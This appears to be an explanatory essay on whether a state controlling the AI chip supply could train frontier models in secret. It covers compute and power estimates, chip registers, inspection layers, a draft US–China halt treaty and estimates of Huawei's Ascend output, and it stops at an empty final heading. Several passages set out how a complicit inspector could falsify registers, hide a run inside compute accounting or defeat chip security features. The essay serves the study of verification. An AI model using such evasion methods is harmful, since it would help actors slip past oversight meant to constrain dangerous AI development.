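# Could a state that controls the supply of AI chips train advanced models in secret?

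## What a secret training run needs, and what a controlling state can hide

Covert AI training means training an AI model while hiding it from people who have a right to know about it or are trying to find out. It becomes a policy problem once governments restrict the training of the most capable systems, because a party that secretly breaks the limit gains an advantage over everyone who respects it. Most writing on the subject is about several states that agree to a limit and monitor one another. The problem is harder when one state or agency, here called the controlling state, both controls the supply chain for AI chips and runs the inspections, because it may itself be the violator.

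No state controls the whole AI chip supply chain today, but so few firms dominate it that state control is a realistic possibility. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines. A state with legal power over a few of these firms, or a treaty body that inherited such power, would come close to controlling the supply.

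### How training works

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training program runs text through the model to predict each next word, measures the error, and changes every parameter slightly to reduce it. In pretraining, the main phase, the program repeats this over trillions of words. A later phase, post-training, adjusts the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

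Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At two-fifths of that speed, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4.

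Developers split the work among tens of thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. This makes a training cluster dense and rather fragile. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that copper cable works between racks up to about 3 metres and optical links to about 50 metres at the first layer of switches, so the racks must stand close together. Nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove day and night for months.

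Parts also fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 145,000 would have one about every twenty minutes. Software can restart a run from a saved copy, but someone still has to reseat loose connectors and clean fibre. A secret run therefore needs technicians on site as well as engineers to write and tune the training code, and each of them would know something about the run.

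### From FLOP to megawatts

The calculation that links a run to a building is short. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, sets out the version that its developers used to check their models against the EU's AI Act:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation

A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 347 million chip-hours on H100s, assuming a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves). Finishing in 100 days would require about 145,000 chips. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip for the whole site, including servers, switches and cooling, the run would draw roughly 145 to 215 megawatts (MW).

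Utilisation is the least certain of these assumptions. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% on a much smaller run with older chips, which would raise the requirement to about 275,000 chips. The totals in *Thomson* imply about 65%, which would lower it to 89,000. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 102,500 chips for 100 days, or 56% utilisation. For an experienced team, 100,000 to 145,000 H100s is a fair range, though Epoch warns that the inputs to its estimate rest on vague public statements by xAI.

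The power figure of 1 kilowatt per chip is better supported, though if anything it is a little low for H100s. Epoch estimates about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. It starts from the H100's maximum of 700 watts, multiplies by 2.03 to account for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and takes three-quarters of the result because average draw is below peak. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, gives 130 to 180 MW for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a capital cost of three to five billion dollars. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so they need less power for the same computation.

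The bigger doubt concerns the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP figure. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but larger ones may be unpublished. Developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, in which case Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Even the estimates it labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and the "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that pace would mean a run of 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would take some 725,000 H100s 100 days. Growth isn't guaranteed, however, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. A state can plan for 145,000 chips if it only wants to match the largest known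 run, but it may need several times as many to beat whatever its rivals have not published.

The total also leaves out the experiments that come before the final run, because Epoch uses "training compute" to mean that run alone. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describing such experiments as essential before a developer commits to a long and costly pretraining run. A secret project would have to hide these experiments too, run them before the restrictions begin, or pass them off as permitted research.

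The example run is small compared with the industry, though. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), a Russian news report that cites Epoch's data, puts the largest single site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.11 million H100-equivalents in early November 2026. The run would occupy about an eighth of it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, so 200 MW is about one per cent of the total or less.

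### Fewer chips, more time

A state that can't hide 145,000 chips can use fewer and wait longer, because the formula depends only on the product of chips and time. With the same assumptions as before:

| Length of run | H100s needed | Power at 1 to 1.5 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 145,000 | 145–215 MW |
| 9 months | 54,000 | 54–80 MW |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 40–60 MW |
| 4 years | 10,000 | 10–15 MW |

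Commercial developers would not choose the four-year run in the bottom row. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because software and hardware improve so fast that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. It estimates that better algorithms alone bring about a threefold gain each year. A halt on training might weaken this argument. If the halt also slowed research, the tools would improve less, and a violator with no open competitor could take longer. Keeping the run secret and the ageing chips working for four years would still be hard.

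A state could also split the run among sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let many modest clusters, for example of 5,000 chips each, carry out one large run together. The 100-day example would then need 29 such sites of 5 to 7.5 MW each, below the roughly 10 MW at which satellite searches are reliable. However, the chips would communicate more slowly, and information could leak from any of the 29 sites.

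Better algorithms also reduce the total computation that a given level of capability requires, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. Several proposed treaties would forbid runs far smaller than Grok 4's. Koopmanschap and Barten list four strict limits, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. On the assumptions above, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and draws 3 to 4 MW. Breaking such a limit is much easier than training a frontier model in secret, but only a frontier model would let the controlling state match the best systems elsewhere.

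### Three ways to catch a violator

Koopmanschap and Barten begin from the principle that wherever enough capacity exists to break an agreement, that capacity must sit under a control regime. They divide the job into three parts, which correspond to three practical ways of catching a violator:

- A chip register follows each new chip from the factory to a known data centre, so that nobody can build up an unrecorded stock.
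- Inspectors at declared sites, the data centres that operators have reported, check that the chips there do only permitted work. They can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared jobs.
- Outside observation looks for capacity that nobody declared, by means of satellite images, electricity data, intercepted communications, informants and public records.

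A controlling state would run this scheme's register and inspections itself, and it would need to falsify only a small part of the register. The example run needs 0.7% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch counts worldwide, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of those might remain without a traceable owner even after further research. An agency that counts the factory's output could falsely record a few wafers in every hundred as defective. Outsiders could check its count only against their own estimates of production.

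The state could more simply exploit the inspections, because it would not need to hide any chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its chips' work and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose that a controlling state has a million declared H100s. They supply 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and the example run uses 347 million, about 4%. An inspector would have to account for the chips' use to within a few per cent to rule the run out, and a complicit inspector would sign off without doing so. Satellite images would not reveal the run, because the data centre would already be declared.

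Scher and Thiergart give the common advice to track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because chips pass through a narrow supply chain while hidden sites may be hard to find. This seems right for the situation they have in mind, in which the United States and China check on each other, but it helps little when the body that tracks the chips is the suspect. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden capacity will break down first, while the register and the inspections keep working. The controlling state would therefore hold the durable tools, and everyone else would be left with outside observation. The paper does not address this case, since it leaves aside who operates the regime and how two powers would check each other's enforcement.

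Some of the literature also addresses problems other than secret training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts 28 candidate mechanisms into four groups by target, and only one group deals with covert projects. The others cover declared organisations, declared chips and the general spread of the technology.

A state that controls the register and the inspections may still be exposed. Keeping a false register requires clerks, factory managers and inspectors who either know about the deception or take care not to ask. Any of them may talk, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten count whistleblowers among the means of finding hidden capacity. The state's control may also be partial. If foreign inspectors join the teams, or another government keeps its own copy of the factory records, their findings or records may contradict the false register. To the extent that the state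 alone controls the records and the sites, the case against it rests mainly on outside observation.

### Who fails to see, and when

A training run can be secret from some groups but not others. A rival government has spies, satellites and intercepts, and may learn of a run but say nothing to protect its sources. Independent researchers can use permits, company documents and commercial satellite images, and they publish what they find. The state's own public, including its press and legislature, may have the least information, particularly where secrecy laws cover the project. A foreign intelligence service could therefore know about a run when the parliament that funded it does not. Whether such a run counts as secret depends on whether the concern is a rival's ability to stop or respond to it, or the public's ability to hold the government to account.

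The timing of detection matters as much, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another place, and finding the data centre afterwards does not undo the training. By a strict test, a run is therefore unseen if no outside observer, meaning anyone who can look without the controlling state's permission, establishes that it is under way before it ends. A run still counts as unseen if outsiders only suspect it, or if they know that a large data centre exists but cannot tell what its chips are doing.

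On this test the slow run loses some of its appeal. Training for four years on 10,000 chips gives observers about fourteen times as long to notice as training for 100 days on 145,000, so the chance of discovery in any one month would have to be about fourteen times lower for the slow run to be equally likely to stay secret. Observers could also notice the state collecting chips and fitting out a site, which for a fast run may well take longer than the training. Rivals also need time to respond after they discover a run. If a rival learns of a 100-day run on day 95, it has five days to protest, threaten or sabotage. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow a detection.

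## The proposed US–China halt on large training runs: who keeps the chip register

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say who would operate a control regime. A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China jointly lead a coalition to halt the development of artificial superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. The treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop such development. They concede that the political will does not exist yet, but their text is detailed enough to show where a dishonest member could hide a training run.

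### What the draft would ban and count

Under the draft, nobody in the coalition could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect could be trained further with at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A developer who wanted to use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. Training could start only after inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the site, had approved it in writing. Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone could train freely.

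The ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and slightly below the computation used to train some near-frontier models of 2025. Scher and colleagues set these limits low to leave a margin, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms keep raising what a fixed amount of computation achieves. On the assumptions behind the Grok 4 example, about 290 H100s drawing less than half a megawatt could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

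To monitor such runs, members would have to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. By the proposal's calculations, 16 H100s running in a fast low-precision format at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Under the slower assumptions of the Grok 4 example, the times are 18 days and five years.

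Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is hard to police. They consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, which agrees with the satellite detection floor of roughly 10 megawatts. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the ban in about a month, so a state could violate the treaty with a cluster much smaller than others could reliably detect. A run the size of Grok 4's would take the same cluster 40 years.

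### Who writes the entries

Each member state would compile its own part of the chip register. It would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit on its territory, bring the chips into declared sites, and submit a list of their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would then update the list at least every 90 days. Large commercial data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned as long as inspectors had access. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Any later move would need approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, which would make it harder to write off good chips as defective.

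Monitoring would start with the production of memory and logic chips and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Any plant that monitors could not cover would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

The lists would go to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, overseen by an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and it would appoint the agency's head and could recall them. Either member could veto the agency's actions. The agency would have to pass everything it received to both countries unfiltered, and each country would run its own verification effort with its own intelligence services. The agency and both countries would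 therefore each hold the register, and the United States would notice if a Chinese entry contradicted its own intelligence.

This check is weaker when the suspect is the United States or China. A visit to a suspected undeclared site (a "challenge inspection") needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. The inspected state would also have to accept the individual inspectors. Military and intelligence data centres might have more automated monitoring and allow foreigners less physical access. According to the draft, gathering the chips may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for them. The draft relies on intelligence and challenge inspections to make up for this, but it also says that states may be unable to spy on work inside a rival's military facilities.

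Taiwan, where TSMC is based, poses a further difficulty. The drafters suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors, much as it does for nuclear safeguards. If Chinese inspectors could not enter the Taiwanese plants, the United States and its partners would keep the count of most new chips, and to Beijing the United States would look much like a state that controls the chip supply. Washington would need an independent count of the chips China makes, including Huawei's AI chips.

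### How many chips would escape

MIRI has answered, in a post by one member of its team, the objection that countries would simply cheat. He assumes that leaders who shared even part of the team's fear would accept intrusive checks, and would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused them. He calls this "verification at gunpoint". He therefore argues that the checks would work once governments had agreed to them, and sets aside whether they would agree.

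He expects monitors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. He guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, but says nobody knows. Some owners would hide chips before the treaty took effect. Others might buy gaming graphics cards and modify them for AI, though he thinks observers would easily notice that. He also expects the hidden stock to shrink, because chips fail with time and use, but he knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

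On the assumptions used for Grok 4, 10,000 H100s, the low end of this range, would pass the draft's limit in three days but would need four years for a run of Grok 4's size. At the high end, 500,000 would complete that run in about a month. MIRI's researcher thinks the number would probably be too low to be a major concern, but the upper part of his range could support a covert frontier run. Chips that escaped in many small lots would be scattered, though, and a cheat would have to bring them together or link them without anyone noticing. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about a million chips without a traceable owner is twice the top of the MIRI researcher's range, but it reflects what research could trace, without the legal powers and inspections the treaty would add.

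His guess is a poor fit for a state that controls the chip supply, because it concerns chips that go undetected by people looking for them, and such a state decides for itself how hard to look. Its hidden stock also would not have to shrink, because it could replace worn-out chips with new ones from production that it counts itself.

The post also relies on few people having the necessary skills. The researcher guesses that if the 500 leading researchers stopped frontier work, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate, so auditors could concentrate on a small group. Inspectors would also compare the code of every declared run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with a list of approved techniques, which would stop a covert project from testing new methods at scale on monitored chips. He concedes that chip controls alone would do little to limit research. In one early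 study of recent innovations, about two-thirds had needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A project with its own hidden chips would also avoid the code check.

### Six layers of verification and a dishonest inspector

It is easier to judge whether such checks hold against the state that runs them by taking them one at a time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the American research organisation RAND, sorts the options into six largely independent layers, each of which could confirm compliance by itself if governments built it fully. The paper deals with work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, so it covers a covert frontier run but not the smallest violations of the draft treaty.

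Baker and colleagues assume a "prover" who claims to follow the rules and a "verifier" who checks. Their prover can be as strong as a government that gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to collude, but their verifier is always a separate party. The verdicts below apply to a case where one state fills both roles. They are inferences from how each layer works, and Baker and colleagues do not draw them.

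Security features inside the chips don't work against a state that controls the chipmakers. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which can make the chip log its work and sign the log with a secret key. The log could show which code and data produced a given model. In a stricter version, chips would slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. But the chip's maker normally approves the software, so a state that controls the makers could approve software that keeps no log. It could also license its own chips indefinitely while everyone else's remained restricted. A foreign buyer could take a chip apart and compare its circuits with the published design, but would learn nothing about the chips that the state had kept. The technology is unreliable even with an honest inspector. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module.

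Network taps are separate devices that log a sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Analysts check whether the traffic fits the job that the operator declared. Training needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so an undeclared run should stand out. Both sides would have to vet the devices, because a tap could also be used for spying. If one state installs the taps, keeps the logs and reads them, this layer fails too, because that state can leave a data hall without any taps.

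Analog sensors measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and inspectors use the readings for compute accounting, backed by reruns of some declared jobs. Baker and colleagues expect the resulting estimates to be imprecise, which helps a dishonest inspector. A covert run needs a few per cent of a large site's work, and this could pass as measurement error without anyone forging a reading, so the sensors fail as well. Someone outside the fence could still measure the site's waste heat, and perhaps its electricity use, but this would only confirm that a declared data centre was busy.

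Whistleblower programmes would still be somewhat useful. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, employees can confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, meet the verifier regularly in person, and report anonymously, perhaps for a reward. If the violator runs the programme, employees who use it are reporting to the people who broke the rule, but they can still take the information to a foreign government or a newspaper. Many people would be in that position. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors without counting Microsoft's staff, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini 1,254, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Tampering with chips would involve more people. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally notice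 a change to an existing chip's design. But a state can choose a small group and watch it closely, and the group can get smaller as AI systems take over more engineering work.

Interviews can catch guilty staff who contradict themselves or lie badly, but only if the questioner wants the truth. A state questioning its own accomplices has no reason to notice their lies. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials question each other's researchers, which would make interviews somewhat useful, although an official from the researcher's own country might be in the room.

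Other governments can still gather intelligence on a suspected state whatever the chip register shows, because this doesn't require the state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They also say that the effectiveness of national intelligence is unclear and that third parties find its results hard to check. A government that correctly identified a covert run might therefore fail to convince others.

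The same reasoning gives different results when a rival takes part in the inspections, or when two powers that share control decide to cheat together:

| Layer | A rival also inspects | The controlling state inspects alone | Two controlling states collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Could work if the rival can vet the chips | Fails | Fails |
| Network taps | Could work if both sides vet the devices | Fails | Fails |
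| Analog sensors | Could work for large violations | Fails | Fails |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could work | Keep some force, since staff can turn to outsiders | Keep less force, since fewer governments would protect them |
| Interviews | Keep some force | Fail | Fail |
| National intelligence | Works | Still works through other states' agencies | Keeps some force through the remaining agencies |

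The entries in the rival's column are conditional because the technical layers do not yet exist in a form that would resist a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect this to remain true until research makes substantial progress. In the near term, even an honest regime would therefore depend heavily on people and spies, which are also the only checks that would still work under a dishonest one.

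### Rivals and partners

The case for trusting the draft treaty rests on the rivalry between the two powers. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they rely on this suspicion to make the system work. Each side would receive the full register, inspect the other's sites and run its own intelligence operation, with a strong motive to find a violation. Washington and Moscow set a precedent by inspecting each other directly under the nuclear arms treaties. Baker and colleagues think that other countries could rely on this rivalry too. A third state with weak intelligence services might reasonably trust the United States to catch China, and China to catch the United States, because each has an interest in doing so.

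Rivalry would not remove a state's right to block a challenge inspection, but using that right would raise the rival's suspicion. In nuclear non-proliferation, as Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is in violation. The rival could therefore treat a refusal as some evidence of a violation, though it would not learn what was inside the building. If the site was military, the rival could not easily distinguish a covert run from ordinary secrecy.

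If a single state controlled the chip supply, no second government would receive the raw register or have people at the factories, and the state would have no need to refuse inspections because it would order them itself. Collusion between two controllers would have nearly the same result. Under the draft, the agency must give all its information to the United States and China but has no such duty to other members. Other members could request a challenge inspection, but those two would decide on it. If they colluded, third states would lose the assurance they draw from the rivalry, and they might not know it, since the two powers could go on inspecting each other and reporting that all was well.

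If the two governments colluded on a covert run, each would have to trust that the other wasn't hiding a second project from it. Two bureaucracies would know the secret instead of one, and either government could expose the other if relations soured. These are reasons to think a joint run is less likely than a national one, or at least less durable, but a 100-day run doesn't need a durable partnership.

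The authorities might also have a legitimate reason to train large models. Under the draft, the agency could permit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless a Council member vetoed them. MIRI's post discusses a bolder idea, a closely supervised "shadow" project in which the international authorities would try to reproduce what a covert effort could achieve with the chips it might have. The post is undecided about the idea, comparing it both to security testing and to chasing a ghost off a cliff. Such a project would seriously complicate outside monitoring, because an observer who discovered a large training run at an official site would have found something the rules allowed, and would have to accept the authorities' account of its purpose.

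### What an inspection gives away

Even honest states have reasons to keep inspectors out. Mark Daley argued in 2026 that the more assurance an inspection gives, the more secrets it exposes. The problem is acute for AI, because an inspector with enough access to a model to establish how it was made may also be able to steal it, along with the training methods and users' data.

A small disagreement can be enough to make such a trade fail, as happened when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests in 1963. They needed a way to find out whether a suspicious tremor was an earthquake or an underground explosion. Moscow, which regarded inspectors as likely spies, would accept three visits a year to its territory, while Washington wanted seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. The MIRI draft is generous by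 comparison, since it allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. But its inspectors would have a harder search, because an underground test shakes the ground, while a cluster of 1,000 chips in a warehouse might give them no reason to choose that warehouse.

Baker and colleagues hope that technology can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. The prover would encrypt its models and data, and a computer that both sides had secured would test them and release only a short answer, such as pass or fail. The prover would control what information left the room, and the verifier would supply and operate the machines. This works only if the two parties guard against each other. A state that supplied the machines and also controlled the room could produce whatever answer it liked. If outsiders asked to see more, it would say the information was too sensitive to share.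 An honest state would say the same, so the refusal would not show whether the state was cheating.

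## Huawei's AI chips: how well outsiders count a state's own production

A state that keeps inspectors out of its factories can't completely hide how many chips it makes. The draft US–China agreement would put monitors in chip plants, but without such an agreement outsiders have to estimate production from trade figures, leaks and the chips themselves. China is the best available test of how well they can do this, because it is building an AI chip industry, led by Huawei and its Ascend processors, that foreign governments cannot audit. China doesn't control most of the world's chip supply, but it could still keep back some of its own chips, possibly without anyone abroad noticing.

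### What leaves a trace abroad

Of the stages of chip production, design gives outsiders the least to count. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that Chinese chip designers still rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A licence for this software may show that a firm is designing chips, but not how many it will make.

Sales of chipmaking machines are easier to count. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. Since 2019 the United States and the Netherlands have kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. Chinese plants use older deep ultraviolet machines and print the finest layers in several passes. According to the committee, China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the big foreign toolmakers, and its share of ASML's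 deep ultraviolet sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

Such figures show how much equipment entered the country, but not what happened to it afterwards. American officials need China's permission to check on a machine, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them. The committee also cites a press report that Chinese plants have upgraded old ASML machines with second-hand parts, so a count of machines may understate what the plants can produce.

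Wafer capacity sets only a loose upper limit on chip output. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report that relays the Wall Street Journal, puts China's output of advanced wafers at about 30,000 a month in 2025. Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon called dies, each about 665 square millimetres, and roughly 80 dies fit on a standard wafer. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) relays a Mizuho Securities estimate that the 910C's yield, or working share, was about 30%. At that yield, each wafer would provide 24 good dies, enough for 12 chips, and 30,000 wafers a month would provide more than four million chips a year. No published estimate comes near that. Some of the wafers may use older processes, and the advanced production lines also make smartphone processors.

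High-bandwidth memory sets a tighter limit. It consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor, and without it an AI chip is idle much of the time for lack of data. Epoch AI estimates Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted exports in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascends. Memory made in China is harder to track. Epoch AI expects two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC, to supply enough for about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. But the House committee says CXMT has not reached mass production and China has virtually no domestic supply.

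Packaging, which joins the dies and memory into one unit, wastes some of both. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that about three-quarters of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

Outsiders can also buy a finished chip and take it apart. This can reveal who made each component but not how many chips exist, and it works only on chips that have left the state's control.

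### The dies that TSMC made

A teardown exposed a large breach of the export controls on Huawei, which has been under a strict American ban since 2020. In October 2024, according to the House committee, researchers found that TSMC had made the main computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC had made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. TSMC has since faced a possible $1 billion penalty. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C also found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

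The quantities are less certain. The committee gives nearly three million dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives more than 2.9 million, and CSIS, citing government sources, gives more than two million. If each 910C uses two dies and a quarter of the chips are lost in packaging, the CSIS figure is enough for about 750,000 910Cs and the SemiAnalysis figure for about 1.1 million. By Epoch AI's conversion, a 910C has about 77% of an H100's computing power on paper. It may have less in use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who put it at 60%. At either percentage, 2.9 million dies would equip four to six clusters the size of the one in the Grok 4 example.

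The discovery came after Huawei already had the dies, and SemiAnalysis credits this "die bank" with carrying the company's production through 2024 and 2025. The teardown also could not show how many dies there were. Officials could look into that because the manufacturer was a Taiwanese company that depends on American goodwill and had sold the dies to an identifiable customer. If SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made them, a teardown would have found a Chinese die in a Chinese chip, as everyone expected, and the order records would have stayed in China.

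### Competing estimates of Ascend output

Some Chinese production is easy to count. Cambricon, a smaller rival of Huawei, reported in its annual accounts that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to combine other analysts' estimates. According to The Wire China, a news magazine, Nvidia told the US government in a report that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* relied on anonymous people who knew Huawei's plans.

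| Origin of the estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 at most | – |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 700,000 | – |
| Mizuho Securities | 700,000 | – |
| Wall Street Journal's sources | about 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | – |
| Nvidia | 1 million | – |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |

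Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 to one million Ascend chips. Epoch AI's estimate is 800,000, which it converts to about 530,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, the lowest estimate would equal about 130,000 H100s, slightly too few for the 100-day example run, and the highest would equal about 660,000, enough for four such runs at once.

The Commerce Department's figure probably leaves out some chips. Epoch AI suspects that it covers only chips made entirely in China, without TSMC's dies or foreign memory. Huawei's revenue also suggests an undercount. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts the company's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. If Huawei had sold 200,000 processors, the average price would have been $37,500, well above the roughly $25,000 that Nvidia received for the stronger H100. Sales of a million would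 imply $7,500 each, less than Cambricon charged for a much weaker product. Neither price is plausible, although the revenue figure may include other goods.

Excluding the official figure, the totals for 2025 range from 700,000 to a million chips, a factor of 1.4. Similar totals can represent different amounts of computing power. Bernstein assumed equal numbers of the 910B and the 910C, while SemiAnalysis thought that four-fifths were 910Cs, which are more than twice as powerful. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's 700,000 chips equal about 390,000 H100s, a quarter below Epoch AI's own total.

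The people who make these estimates may also have reasons to prefer high or low ones. A low estimate suggests that the US government's export controls are working, while a high one helps Nvidia argue that the controls only hand the Chinese market to Huawei. These motives don't prove either estimate wrong, but the two estimates furthest apart come from the government and Nvidia, which have the most at stake in the policy.

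Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line in 2026. This does not confirm the 1.5 million chips in the other estimates, because each 910C takes two dies. Making 600,000 of them would use 1.2 million dies and leave enough for at most 400,000 single-die chips, or a million chips in total.

Epoch AI and the Wall Street Journal agree on 1.5 million, but their estimates may not be independent. Epoch AI bases its figure on the memory supply, but half of it is 750,000 units of the new Ascend 950PR, a number from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's target. The Journal's sources also mentioned 750,000 of the 950 series. Both numbers may come from the same internal Huawei plan, and a state that wanted to mislead foreigners could leak such a plan.

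These estimates are good enough to compare China's industry with America's, but not to reveal a covert run. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its ranges. The example run's 145,000 H100s would take 27% of Huawei's output in 2025, or 16% of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Epoch AI's 90% range for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000, a spread of 170,000, which is more than the run needs. Outsiders could not enforce a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP this way, since the 2,900 H100s needed to break it are about half a per cent of a year's production.

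However, a hidden stock of Ascends would be less useful for training than the conversion suggests. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant mainly for one stage of running finished models. China may therefore have to hide more chips than the conversion implies, at least until its software improves.

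### The worldwide count and its ceiling

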